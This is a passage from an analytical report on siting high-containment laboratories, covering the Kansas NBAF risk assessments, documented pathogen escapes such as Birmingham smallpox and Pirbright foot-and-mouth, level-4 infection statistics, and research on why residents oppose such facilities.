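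The committee's chairman, Ronald Atlas, said that policymakers had to decide whether the risks were acceptable, according to the Lawrence Journal-World (2010). Congress ordered DHS to revise the assessment and again held back the construction money until the NRC had checked the revision.

### The revised assessment and the 0.11 percent

DHS's contractors finished the new assessment in February 2012. They used event trees, a standard method for complex plants such as nuclear reactors. An event tree starts with an accident and the amount of virus available to escape, then follows the virus past each barrier. At each barrier, the analysts estimate the chance of failure and how much virus gets through whether the barrier fails or holds. They multiply the chances along each path and add the results for all paths that end outside the building. The contractors did this for 142 kinds of event, including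 tornadoes and earthquakes.

The total was 0.11 percent over 50 years, according to the National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions*, the final chapter of its 2012 review. The return period is then about 45,000 years. (The NRC gives one in 46,000 a year, because the published percentage is rounded.)

Most of that small risk came from natural disasters. Ron Trewyn, Kansas State University's vice president for research, told the public radio station KBIA that without tornadoes and earthquakes the figure fell to 0.008 percent. The 70 percent is best compared with this lower figure because it came from accidents in ordinary work, in which virus left on contaminated objects or in the airways of workers who wore no respirators.

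| Estimate | Chance in 50 years | Return period |
|---|---|---|
| DHS's 2010 figures, as the NRC combined them | Nearly 70 percent | About 42 years |
| DHS's 2012 figure for all events | 0.11 percent | About 45,000 years |
| DHS's 2012 figure without tornadoes and earthquakes | 0.008 percent | About 625,000 years |

In less than two years, the estimated frequency of escapes fell about 1,100-fold, and that of escapes through ordinary work fell about 15,000-fold. At the 2010 rate, an outbreak costing $9 billion to $50 billion would mean an average loss of $0.2 billion to $1.2 billion a year. The upper figure is more than the cost of building a new laboratory every two years. At the 2012 rate, the average loss would be at most about $1 million a year. Whether the site was sensible depended almost entirely on which estimate of escape frequency was closer to the truth.

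### What the redesign explains

The building's design did improve between the two assessments. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of Design, Operations, and Response Planning* reports that the second committee examined the plans, then 65 percent complete, and found that the designers had addressed the problems raised in 2010. The plans now included a hardened zone to protect the containment area in winds of up to 228 miles per hour, a sensible precaution in a town where a tornado had done about $20 million of damage to the university in June 2008. The committee called the plans sound and accepted that better design might explain some of the lower estimate.

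The stronger design cannot explain much of the fall in estimated risk. The committee found that the analysts had not clearly included the design changes in their calculations. For tornadoes, they had ignored much of the building's added strength, which made the estimated risk too high. Stronger walls also would not stop a worker from carrying the virus out in their nose.

The main change for that route was a respirator rule. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of Accident Event Modeling* (2012) notes that workers without respirators had contributed about half of the 70 percent, and that DHS now assumed everyone near infected animals would wear one. If respirators removed this route completely and halved the frequency of escapes, the return period would double to about 83 years, and the chance of an escape over 50 years would still be 45 percent. Respirators therefore account for a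 factor of about two in the 15,000-fold drop in the estimated frequency of escapes.

The committee also doubted that the rule was realistic, because foot-and-mouth laboratories elsewhere did not require respirators. In experiments with a couple of strains at Plum Island and at Pirbright in England, workers who showered and changed their clothes did not pass the virus on. The 70 percent figure may therefore be too high, since about half of it came from a route that may be less dangerous than DHS assumed in 2010.

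### What changed assumptions explain

Much of the remaining gap seems to come from favourable inputs, though nobody has published a full breakdown. The committee checked a sample and found several that were too optimistic:

- **Amount of virus.** For some laboratory procedures the analysts assumed 36,000 infectious units per millilitre. The committee thought this was at least 100 times too low, since ordinary cultures contain 100,000 to 10 million.
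- **Respirator failure.** They assumed that 2.5 percent of respirators would fail and cited a study of people in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. The failure rate in that study was about 75 percent.
- **Poor fit.** A published study had found failures of about 25 percent when masks fitted badly. The analysts used a tenth of that, on the grounds that the laboratory would require a good fit.
- **Human error.** On at least one route, they assumed that staff would make several times fewer mistakes than people with similar skills in similar laboratories.

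Errors of this kind multiply, so if three inputs along a path are each ten times too low, the result is 1,000 times too low. Applying that correction to the whole 0.008 percent would give a chance of about 8 percent over 50 years, or one escape in roughly 625 years. This is only an illustration, but it shows how a few ordinary-looking choices can make a serious risk look negligible.

The analysts had also treated failures as independent. Suppose a laboratory has two filters in a row, and each fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in a million uses. But poor maintenance might damage both, so that the second fails one time in ten when the first has failed. Both would then fail together once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often. Several safeguards did fail together in the 2018 flood at Fort Detrick.

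But the committee thought the assessment had overstated the earthquake risk. The analysts had used a type of ground shaking that matters for tall buildings, although this one is low, which made damaging earthquakes seem about 20 times too likely. The 0.11 percent estimate was therefore probably too high for earthquakes, its largest part, and too low for the part that depends on people. The committee called the assessment "technically inadequate in critical respects" and an insufficient basis for judging the risk, but added that its flaws did not mean the building itself was flawed.

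Neither figure is a reliable estimate, but the reviewers' criticism of the second was more damaging because DHS had used that figure to argue that the problem was solved. In 2010 DHS's analysts and the committee agreed that human error was the most likely cause of an escape. Two years later DHS ranked human error far below earthquakes, although the region has few earthquakes.

On the day the review came out, Kansas's two senators and its governor issued a joint statement urging construction, according to Agri-Pulse (2012). The Kansas City public radio station KCUR reported widespread disagreement about what the two assessments meant.

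### Open, but not fully working

Officials cut the ribbon in 2023, three years later than DHS had assumed in 2012. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) took the building over from DHS in February 2024. According to *Manhattan's $1.25 billion animal disease research facility not fully operational, report says* (Chilson, 2026), USDA's inspector general examined the handover and found that DHS had not configured the building properly. USDA had also accepted it without a complete commissioning report, the record showing that a building's systems work as designed. Repairs and changes had cost USDA $75.8 million, with more to come. The two laboratories for the most dangerous diseases were not in use, and some spaces still needed work before they could house animals.

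Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas blamed DHS and said that further delays "cannot be tolerated", according to Salina Post's *Moran responds to negative National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility report* (2026). The agriculture secretary had expected the laboratory to be largely operational by the end of 2024. In January 2026 USDA exempted it from the federal hiring freeze so that it could recruit staff. Thierry (2026) reported in *Build-out continues on state-of-the-art animal disease lab* that the move from Plum Island was still under way that August.

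The delay has at least kept the most dangerous work from starting before the building is ready. The findings still matter for the 2012 assessment, which was valid only if the government built, paid for and maintained everything as planned. The NRC committee had warned that any significant departure from the plan would change the risk. Accepting a building without complete proof that its systems work is already a departure. There is no operating record to compare with either estimate, and, as in Boston, a few years without an accident would not show which is closer to the true risk.

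### Whose acceptance, and whose loss

Local acceptance in Kansas came before the risk figures, so it was not a judgement on them. Bidders collected letters of support for a contest that closed in 2006, DHS picked the site in January 2009, and the first risk assessment of the site came out in June 2010. When the NRC derived the 70 percent estimate from that assessment, the state's leaders continued to support the project. If neither a high estimate nor a low one changes a community's official position, that position is weak evidence of how dangerous the laboratory is.

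DHS rated all five mainland sites in the competition as moderate risks, yet their communities' acceptance ranged from full to none. The communities at the two sites with the costliest simulated outbreaks welcomed the laboratory, while the safest site lacked local support. Six sites are too few to establish a pattern, but this one is plausible because states with large livestock industries have the most use for a livestock laboratory and also the most cattle to lose.

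Residents of Manhattan had sensible reasons to accept the laboratory. Foot-and-mouth disease would not make them ill, the jobs would be in their town, and much of the loss from an outbreak would fall elsewhere. In the simulated outbreak near Manhattan, $3.1 billion of the $4.2 billion cost came from lost exports, which would hurt farmers and meat companies across the country. Another $1 billion came from disruption to the industry, and the government's direct costs were about $97 million. *Economic Assessment of FMDv Releases from the National Bio and Agro Defense Facility* (Pendell, Marsh and colleagues, 2015) estimated the effects of several hypothetical releases from the Kansas laboratory and found that farm businesses and consumers would bear most of the cost, followed by government and then other businesses in the affected region.

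In Boston, neighbours feared bearing a local danger for a national benefit. Kansas was closer to the reverse, because the benefits were local and the danger was spread over the whole livestock industry. The level-4 rooms are the main exception, since a worker infected there would first endanger family and colleagues in Manhattan.

How residents feel now is hard to establish. Scoles (2022), in *The future home of the world's most dangerous pathogens*, found that some Kansans had legitimate safety questions and that the laboratory's staff were trying to calm a good deal of fear. News coverage in the summer of 2026 was about delays and money, and the most prominent complaint came from a senator who wanted the laboratory to start work sooner. Ranchers in Nebraska or Texas could have sent DHS a comment in 2008 like anyone else, but none of the four criteria for choosing the site measured what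 they stood to lose.

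## Escapes from laboratories and the infections they caused

Accidents that have happened elsewhere provide a rough check on the risk estimates for Boston and Kansas, which describe hypothetical accidents. This check does not depend on modellers' assumptions or neighbours' opinions, but it is rough because researchers usually learn of an accident only when somebody has chosen to publish it.

### What the reviews counted

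In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched medical journals and three specialist collections of reports, in English, Chinese and German, for people who had caught an infection from laboratory work. They left out exposures that made nobody ill, and found 309 infected people, eight of whom died.

Few of these infections involved the pathogens that high-containment laboratories exist to study. About 81 percent came from agents in risk group 2, 13 percent from group 3, and only three cases from group 4. One type of *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning, accounted for half the total, and 109 of those cases came from a single American outbreak among students and staff in teaching and hospital laboratories.

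Far more people work with *Salmonella* than with Ebola, so these shares do not show that dangerous pathogens are safer to handle. A fair comparison would need infections per hour of work, which hardly anyone publishes. Blacksell and colleagues recorded each pathogen's risk group, not the biosafety level of the room, so their figures cannot be used to rank the four levels by safety.

Newer reviews have found more cases. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) extended the period to 2024 and counted 712 human cases, more than twice the earlier total. Three extra years are unlikely to explain that increase, so much of it probably comes from a wider search. Research laboratories accounted for 276 infections and eight deaths. Clinical laboratories, which test patients' samples and are found in hospitals in every city, accounted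 for 227 infections and five deaths.

Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,126 incidents, including exposures that caused no illness, and found 81 deaths and 148 outbreaks of five or more cases. Their study, *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, covers the longest period. In their statistical models, the odds of a death were about 32 times as high when the agent was in risk group 4. Outbreaks depended more on circumstances, such as who was working, whether staff had properly killed the pathogen in a sample, and whether waste water or contaminated air leaked. High containment was associated with fewer bad outcomes.

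About 13 percent of these incidents became outbreaks, but the chance that an ordinary accident will cause one is lower, because medical journals report outbreaks but not most minor accidents, such as dropped test tubes.

### What the counts miss

Many countries do not require laboratories to report infections, according to Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023). Blacksell and colleagues warn that their total may be only "the tip of the iceberg".

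Canada gives some idea of how many laboratory infections go unpublished, because its law requires licensed laboratories to report them. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine accidents that led to infection in six years. Blacksell and colleagues, who searched publications, found three Canadian infections in almost 22 years. The yearly rate in the official system is about 11 times higher. The numbers are small and the definitions may differ, but a search of publications seems to miss most infections even in a country with good records.

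Compulsory reporting still depends on workers recognising an accident and admitting to it. A Brazilian study, *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals*, compared workers' questionnaire answers with the official accident forms and found that 13 of 29 accidents (45 percent) had no form. These included burns and falls, and the workers were not in level-4 suits, but the rate is still far above the one implied by the 2012 Boston assessment, between one unreported needlestick in 100 and one in 10,000.

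The most reassuring evidence comes from the American reporting system for the most dangerous pathogens. Laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved an infected worker, none of whom died or infected anyone else, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. However, the system counts only infections that somebody recognises, and Boston University took months to recognise its tularemia cases.

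A mild infection can easily pass for something the worker caught at home, so the recorded number of infections is a minimum. The count of large escapes is probably closer to complete, because an outbreak of a rare disease is hard to overlook. But a government can hide even a large escape, as Soviet officials did when they blamed tainted meat for a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk that had come from a military plant.

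### Four escapes

Blacksell and colleagues also listed 16 escapes between 2000 and 2021, in which a pathogen got out of the equipment or rooms that should have held it. In twelve of these, or about one every two years, the pathogen got outside the laboratory. Blacksell and colleagues attributed ten of the 16 escapes to mistakes in procedure and one to an engineering failure, and gave no cause for the other five. These findings support the scientists in Boston who worried more about staff than about the building.

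Most of the 12 did little harm. Four are known to have infected people or animals outside the laboratory: a release of poliovirus from a vaccine facility in India, and the escapes at Beijing, Pirbright and Lanzhou. The table adds the best-documented earlier case, in Birmingham.

| Escape | Setting | Containment | Known toll | Earlier objections from neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox, Birmingham, 1978 | Medical school in a large English city | A locked room with a safety cabinet, but no airlock or shower | Two people infected, one of whom died | No record found |
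| SARS, Beijing, 2004 | National research institute in the capital | Virus treated at level 3, then used in an ordinary laboratory | 11 people infected, one of whom died | No record found |
| Foot-and-mouth disease, Pirbright, 2007 | Research and vaccine site near farms in southern England | Category 4, the strictest British grade for animal diseases | Eight farms infected, 1,578 animals culled | No record found |
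| Brucellosis, Lanzhou, 2019 | Vaccine factory in a large Chinese city | No published level | 10,528 people infected | No record found |

The last column is weaker evidence than the others because investigators looked into ducts, drains and working methods, and had no particular reason to ask about protest. A complaint to a local official could easily be missing from their reports, and in China residents would also have had fewer ways to object in public.

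### Smallpox in Birmingham

Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked on the floor above the University of Birmingham's smallpox laboratory, fell ill on 11 August 1978. Her doctors took 13 days to suspect smallpox, which had just disappeared from nature. She died a month after her first symptoms. Her mother caught the disease and recovered. Henry Bedson, the head of the laboratory, took his own life during the investigation.

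The government's inquiry had no doubt that the virus came from the laboratory. *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (Shooter, 1980) gives the most probable route as a service duct with badly fitting panels. It ran from the laboratory's outer room to a small room upstairs, where Parker telephoned suppliers several times a day. Staff had handled the strain on 24 and 25 July, and on the 25th Parker placed an unusually large number of orders. When investigators released harmless tracer particles in the laboratory, some reached the telephone room.

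The route of infection remains unproven. A colleague who visited both places might have carried the virus on hands or clothes, and some smallpox experts doubted that routine work could put enough virus into the air. Magistrates later dismissed a prosecution of the university, and the minister who published the inquiry's report wrote that nobody had explained how the infection occurred.

The Shooter report is more conclusive about the official checks, which had failed. Government advisers approved the laboratory in 1976 after an inspector's half-day visit. The inspector saw no smallpox work in progress and relied on Bedson's reputation for care, which persuaded the advisers to overlook the missing airlock and shower. By the summer of 1978 Bedson was busy with administration, and the staff were hurrying to finish before the laboratory's work on the virus had to end that December. The pace of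 work had risen perhaps tenfold, and the staff did some of it outside the safety cabinet. WHO inspectors had expressed concern in May but let the work continue.

An earlier outbreak in 1966 infected 73 people in the region with a mild form of smallpox. The first known patient was a photographer in the studio where Parker later worked. The university held no formal inquiry. Shooter thought the photographer had probably caught the virus from the laboratory.

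The inquiry recommended moving Britain's last smallpox laboratory from a densely populated part of London to an isolated place. Its reasons were that fewer people would need vaccination, which carried its own risks, and that staff could control visitors more easily. The recommendation gives official support to the residents' argument against crowded sites, at least for a virus that spreads well between people. But Parker was in danger because she worked in the same building as the Birmingham laboratory, and moving the whole medical school to the countryside would not have protected her.

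### SARS in Beijing

On 25 March 2004 a graduate student at China's National Institute of Virology developed a high fever. Nobody diagnosed SARS for four weeks. In that time she infected her mother, who was caring for her and later died. She also infected a hospital nurse, who infected her own parents and aunt and two patients on the same ward. CDC's *SARS Update* (2004) lists nine cases, including a second student. *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2006) lists 11, because investigators later found antibodies in two other laboratory workers who had been ill in February. The authorities quarantined 862 contacts in Beijing and in Anhui, the student's home province.

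Neither student had entered the institute's level-3 rooms that year. Colleagues had treated the SARS virus with detergents in a level-3 room to kill it, then used the supposedly dead material in an ordinary laboratory where all four infected workers had been. Nobody had tested whether the treatment worked. China's health ministry and WHO considered this the most likely cause of the outbreak. WHO added that it had not seen all the details and could not completely rule out other explanations, according to its statement in Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* (2004).

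Garbuglia and colleagues describe the Chinese cases as escapes from a level-3 laboratory. The virus did come from one, but if the investigators are right, most of the infections happened in a room with far weaker protection. The university researchers in Boston who caught tularemia made a similar mistake in trusting a strain they believed harmless. A risk assessment that considers only accidents inside the level-3 rooms would miss both.

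The outbreak followed the pattern that the modellers in Boston later assumed. Three of the four infected workers are not known to have infected anyone, while the fourth started a chain of seven further cases. Those infections spread through a family and hospital care, including at a hospital hundreds of miles away in Anhui, rather than through the streets around the institute. This supports NIH's finding that an infected worker endangers relatives and carers first, wherever they live. The finding does little to reassure a city, however, because an undiagnosed patient will usually go to a hospital there.

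### Foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright

The Institute for Animal Health, which did research for the government, shared the Pirbright site with Merial, a company that made vaccines. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease appeared on a nearby cattle farm. Both organisations were using the strain found there, which scientists did not believe was circulating in nature.

Spratt's *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (2007) identified the drains as the weak point and found no fault in the air filters or the low-pressure rooms. Merial had been growing virus in 6,000-litre batches, and its chemical treatment probably left some of it alive in the waste water, which then ran through old, leaking pipes towards a final treatment plant. Builders were working around the pipes at the time, and their vehicles may have carried contaminated soil to the farm.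 Britain's safety regulator investigated separately and reached the same view of the pipes.

Spratt could not establish this with certainty, or even which organisation the virus came from. The farm virus's genetic sequence differed from Merial's at five positions and from the institute's at six, a difference too small to show which was the source.

The disease reached a second farm within days, and in September it reached six more around Egham, about 20 kilometres away. Gubbins, Wilesmith and colleagues (2008) report that laboratory tests or clinical signs confirmed the infection in 278 of the culled animals.

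The institute, Merial and the environment department had discussed replacing the pipes for several years, but nobody provided the money. The department licensed and inspected the site and also paid for about 65 percent of the institute's work there, so an inspector who demanded new pipes would have been asking their own department for money. Neighbours had as little chance of knowing about the drains as the people of Frederick had of knowing about the leaking tanks at Fort Detrick.

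Evidence of public unease is easier to find after the accident, though it concerns a different site. In June 2008 the *Sixth Report* of the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills noted considerable public attention to a proposed medical research centre in central London that might handle dangerous pathogens.

### Brucellosis in Lanzhou

The Lanzhou factory made a vaccine against *Brucella*, bacteria that people usually catch from livestock. Brucellosis rarely kills, but it can cause fever and joint pain for months. In mid-2019 the factory used expired disinfectant. Local health officials concluded that live bacteria had escaped in its waste gas and that the wind had carried them to people nearby. Blacksell and colleagues report 10,528 infections, 34 times as many as all the laboratory infections in their main count. The figure comes from blood tests, so it probably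 includes people who never felt ill.

This escape best fits what residents of other cities have feared, an invisible cloud drifting out of a building. Brucellosis hardly spreads between people, so a study limited to contagious agents would have left it out. The danger from such a cloud was very small in the Boston assessment, but that laboratory would hold little of each pathogen. A vaccine factory grows bacteria in bulk, and this one seems to have released them for weeks. Merial was also producing on an industrial scale. A neighbour who wants to judge the danger from the air should therefore ask how much of a pathogen the site will grow, as well as which one.

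### Infections at level 4

None of the four escapes came from a level-4 laboratory for human diseases. Infections have occurred in such laboratories, but no public list of those infections is complete. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* explains that earlier lists differ in what they cover and rely largely on people reporting their own accidents.

Known cases go back to 1976, when a British scientist at Porton Down caught Ebola by pricking a thumb with a needle, and survived. Soviet researcher Nikolai Ustinov died of Marburg disease in 1988 after a similar accident, and Russian laboratory workers died of Ebola in 1996 and 2004. Blacksell and colleagues found three risk group 4 infections, of which only the 2004 case was fatal. The other two were cases of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever in Türkiye, where the disease also occurs naturally.

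Counting infections by pathogen misses one further case. In December 2003 a scientist at a military institute in Taiwan caught the SARS virus, a level-3 agent, in a level-4 laboratory. Investigators blamed a contaminated experimental chamber. Health officials traced 74 people who might have been exposed, and none fell ill.

No outbreak followed any of these accidents. People injured by needles usually knew at once what had happened, so doctors could isolate them early. A protective suit does little against a needle, so the Boston calculations depend heavily on whether workers report needlesticks.

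### What 700,000 hours without an infection can prove

NIH's 2012 assessment for Boston cited almost 700,000 working hours at level 4 without a known infection. The foreign cases are consistent with that figure because NIH did not count hours from the laboratories where they happened, but they show that the clean record depends partly on which laboratories are included.

By the return-period formula, an infection rate of λ per hour leaves a chance of exp(−λH) of having none in H hours. That chance falls to 5 percent when

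exp(−λH) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/H ≈ 3/H.

If no infections occur in 700,000 hours, the statistical rule of three gives a 95 percent upper limit of 3/700,000, or about 4.3 infections per million hours.

In a building where staff spend 20,000 hours a year at level 4, that limit would mean about one infected worker every 12 years. This is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, not the most likely one. The table shows how probable a clean record would be at lower rates.

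| True rate of infection | In a laboratory with 20,000 hours a year | Chance of none in 700,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 per million hours | One in about 12 years | 5 percent |
| 1 per million hours | One in 50 years | 50 percent |
| 0.1 per million hours | One in 500 years | 93 percent |
| 0.01 per million hours | One in 5,000 years | 99 percent |

The record makes a rate much worse than one infection in 12 years implausible. But it is little help in telling one in 500 years from one in 5,000, and even at one in 50 years, a record this good would have about an even chance of occurring. The sponsors may be right that the risk is negligible, but they need other evidence to show it, such as how often gloves tear and how reliably staff report accidents. An infection also need not lead to an outbreak. The limit of one in 12 years covers only infections that somebody noticed, although Ebola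 or Marburg disease would be far harder to miss than mild food poisoning.

More hours would narrow the range. One laboratory of this size would need 1,500 years without an infection to show that worker infections happen less than once in 500 years. Fifty such laboratories could together collect those hours in 30 years, if each counted its hours and reported every infection.

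## Why residents object: explanations from research on risk and siting

Danger alone does not explain who protests. Neighbours in Boston and Nagasaki objected for years to laboratories that did not yet hold any level-4 viruses, but there is no known record of objections in Birmingham, Beijing, Pirbright or Lanzhou before pathogens escaped there. Researchers have proposed other explanations, including fear, self-interest, distrust and unfairness, but have tested them mostly on nuclear sites, wind farms and similar projects.

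Tucknott's *Rocky Mountain Laboratories* (2006), a sociology thesis, is one of the few studies of opposition to a laboratory. Tucknott interviewed ten people who had opposed a level-4 laboratory in Hamilton, a small town in Montana where government scientists have studied infectious diseases since the 1920s. The table shows how many of the ten raised each theme.

| Reason for opposing the laboratory | People who gave it, out of ten |
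|---|---|
| The approval process was a formality or ignored their questions | 10 |
| They distrusted the laboratory's scientists or the government | 9 |
| A pathogen might escape | 8 |
| They doubted the case for biodefence research | 7 |
| Choosing a rural town was unfair | 7 |
| The town would gain little money from it | 3 |

Tucknott interviewed only ten people, none of them supporters, so the sample cannot represent the town. The interviews also took place more than a year after the government had decided to build, when opponents had reason to be bitter about the process. But the answers show that people who oppose a laboratory usually have several reasons.

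### Dread and unfamiliar risks

In *Perception of risk* (1987), the American psychologist Paul Slovic described classic research on public fear, in which he and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 hazards by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while risk experts ranked it 20th. But the experts ranked X-rays higher, at seventh, than the League's members, who ranked them 22nd.

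The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year. Lay people could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but they ranked risks by other qualities, which Slovic grouped into dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high when a hazard is deadly, potentially catastrophic, hard to control, unfairly distributed or not freely chosen. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is invisible, new or slow to show its effects.

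Ebola scores high on both criteria. It often kills, and neighbours would not have chosen to be exposed. A newly infected person can feel well for up to three weeks, and hardly anyone in Boston or Hamilton has ever seen a case. Influenza kills far more people in most years, but it is familiar and most patients recover. The contrast resembles the one between nuclear power and X-rays, and it helps to explain why residents steered NIH towards including Ebola among the agents in its 2007 study.

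During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, people felt at risk even in countries where there was virtually no chance of catching the virus, according to *Risk perception during the 2014–2015 Ebola outbreak in Sierra Leone*. Yet in Ghana, much closer to the epidemic, 62 percent of people surveyed around Accra did not feel at risk.

Some fears in Hamilton were out of proportion. Several opponents expected an escaped pathogen to kill huge numbers of people, and one thought the government might kill everyone in the valley to stop an outbreak. NIH's later work for Boston does not support such predictions for level-4 agents.

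The Federation of American Scientists says in *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 8.0* that neighbours who think this research threatens their families often misunderstand it. But it also says that the reports that alarm the public often concern real breaches, such as the one at Boston University.

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why risks that experts consider minor often cause great public concern. They argued that hazards interact with psychological, social and cultural processes, which can strengthen or weaken the public's response. The tularemia infections in Boston are an example. They were trivial if measured by deaths, since nobody died, but residents took them as information about the university's management, which the city's investigators also found to be poor. In that case, strong concern about a small event was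 reasonable.

Rascon, Myers and Johnson (2024) write in *All Pandemics are Local* that the COVID-19 pandemic increased existing worries about level-4 laboratories.

Slovic's work therefore does not show that the public is simply wrong. Accurate information could correct the mistaken belief that Ebola spreads as easily as influenza. But someone who knows the facts may still regard one disaster with 100 deaths as worse than 100 separate deaths, and no risk assessment can refute that preference.

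### Self-interest

The NIMBY account says that people approve of a kind of facility in general and oppose it only near their homes. Public attitudes to level-4 laboratories can look like this. The *Report of the International Conference on Risk Communication Strategies for BSL-4 Laboratories*, from a meeting in Tokyo in 2007, describes people who value the results of the research highly but view the laboratory with concern.

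Surveys about wind farms have tested the NIMBY claim more directly and found little support for it. Maarten Wolsink, a Dutch social scientist, found that people's opinion of how turbines would change the landscape was by far the best predictor of support or opposition. He also found that apparent backyard motives came more from feelings about fairness than from selfishness. Charles Warren and his colleagues surveyed people near wind farms in Scotland and Ireland and found that those living closer to the turbines were more accepting of them, the opposite of what the NIMBY claim predicts.

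These results may not carry over to laboratories. People living near a wind farm can see how it operates and get used to it, but people living near a laboratory see only the building. The Scottish and Irish surveys also covered existing wind farms, and residents who hated them may have moved away before the surveys.

In Hamilton, two of the ten opponents clearly fitted the NIMBY description, since they supported biodefence research but wanted it done elsewhere. Three opposed the research anywhere. The other five gave no opinion on the research, so between two and seven of the ten could be NIMBYs in the strict sense. Tucknott thought most of the opponents' views reflected NIMBY, because most wanted the laboratory out of their town.

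Wanting a high-containment laboratory built elsewhere is not necessarily selfish. One opponent suggested the Nevada Test Site, a desert area where the government once tested nuclear weapons, because it has miles of empty land. The British inquiry into the Birmingham smallpox case also recommended an isolated site, and its members were not protecting their own homes.

Self-interest probably still affects who pays attention, since few people read an environmental impact report for a building in another state. People rarely tell an interviewer that they are being selfish, so interviews and surveys may understate this motive.

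### Distrust

Residents cannot test a laboratory's air filters, so they have to decide whether to believe the people who do. *The Psychological Process of Residents' Acceptance of Local Shale Gas Exploitation*, a paper on shale gas in China, describes how residents rely on trust when they cannot evaluate information themselves. In the models it reviews, people who trust those in charge expect less harm and more benefit, and so are more willing to accept the project.

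*Understanding public trust in information about interim nuclear waste storage* reports that, in a survey about storing nuclear waste after an accident, people who trusted the authorities' information were much more likely to accept the storage site. The odds of trusting that information were about a fifth as high among people who worried about genetic harm from radiation as among those who did not (odds ratio 0.19). If half of the people without that worry trusted the information, only about 16 percent of the worried would.

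The survey cannot show whether distrust or fear came first. Distrust may make people worry, or people who are already afraid may stop believing officials who reassure them. An operator who assumes that distrust came first will try to win trust, but this may change little if fear came first.

Residents' distrust also comes from past local events. The National Research Council found that neighbours of Fort Detrick saw the Army's slow response to their contaminated wells as proof that it did not care about their health. The pollution was real, and the US Environmental Protection Agency had put the polluted part of the base on its list of priority sites for cleanup.

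Opponents in Hamilton had their own evidence. A member of one group told Tucknott that the group had sued NIH for internal documents, and that NIH then handed them over and paid the group's legal fees. Another opponent calculated that the laboratory owed the city about $1 million in water and sewer charges. A third asked how residents could trust a government that would not pay its bills "to do anything right".

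An institution's past conduct is better evidence about safety the more closely it resembles the conduct that safety requires. An unpaid water bill is weak evidence about whether scientists will handle Ebola carefully. Withholding documents is better evidence about whether officials would announce an accident promptly, and Boston University's delay in disclosing the tularemia cases is better still. But distrust often goes further than the evidence supports. One person in Hamilton expected the laboratory to help build biological bombs, a suspicion that had more to do with the government in general than with anything its scientists had done in the town.

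So distrust can be reasonable even if it is weak evidence about whether a pathogen will escape. It is better evidence of what residents would be told if one did. Residents who no longer believe the operator will also discount an accurate study showing that the laboratory is safe as readily as a misleading one.

### Fairness and the offer of money

Laboratory workers face the highest risk, but they have agreed to it. Resnik points out that people who live nearby may never have consented, and argues that a democratic process is the best substitute for asking each of them. He distinguishes a fair outcome, which depends on who bears the risk, from a fair procedure for deciding. The hazardous waste site that endangers the fewest people, for instance, may not be the one that adds least to the burdens of the poor.

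The dispute over remote sites reflects the same conflict. Opponents in Boston quoted an official memo about Hamilton to argue that a laboratory belonged far from large populations. Apparently the same memo angered people in Hamilton, where five of Tucknott's ten interviewees mentioned it. One said it meant that people in the valley were "pretty much sacrificial". A small population lowers the expected number of victims but not the risk to each resident, and a town can fairly ask why its people should bear that risk for the whole country.

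A complaint about unfair risk carries more weight the larger the risk is. A burden close to zero is hardly worth redistributing, and the sponsors in Boston argued along those lines. A complaint about unfair procedure can be valid whatever the size of the risk. All of Tucknott's interviewees thought the outcome had been settled before the public could comment, and they would have had a grievance even if the laboratory were perfectly safe.

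Economists would expect compensation to help, since people who carry a risk for others could share the benefit. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested this in Swiss communities where a nuclear waste site was a real possibility, and published the study as *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). They asked residents whether they would accept the site, and then whether they would accept it if they were paid. *Crowding-out* (2013), an article about the research on the blog Solving for Pattern, gives the results of two surveys.

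| Survey | Accepted without payment | Accepted with payment |
|---|---|---|
| 305 residents | 50.8 percent | 24.6 percent |
| 206 residents | 41.0 percent | 27.4 percent |

In the larger survey, the number who accepted fell from about 155 to 75 when money was offered. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argued that the money had crowded out civic duty, so people who had been willing to do something for their country were less willing to do it as a paid service.

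Other explanations fit these percentages. People may see a large payment as a bribe, or they may suspect that the site is more dangerous than officials admit. The size of the effect may not carry over to real payments for hosting laboratories, because respondents were considering a hypothetical payment and nuclear waste stays dangerous far longer than any laboratory operates.

Not all benefits put people off. Kansas competed for its laboratory, which offered work and research rather than payment for accepting a danger. Musashimurayama wanted the government to pay for shelters and roads, which would also reduce the harm from an accident. No one seems to have repeated the Swiss experiment with a laboratory, so nobody knows whether its neighbours would react to cash in the same way.

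### What neighbours know

Residents may also object because they know something that experts have missed. A well-known example comes from Cumbria, a hilly region in north-west England, where rain deposited radioactive caesium after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986. The government restricted sheep sales and at first expected the problem to last only weeks, but some farms remained under restrictions for decades. Scientists had relied on their knowledge of clay soils, which bind caesium, but grass kept absorbing it from the acid, peaty soils of the hills.

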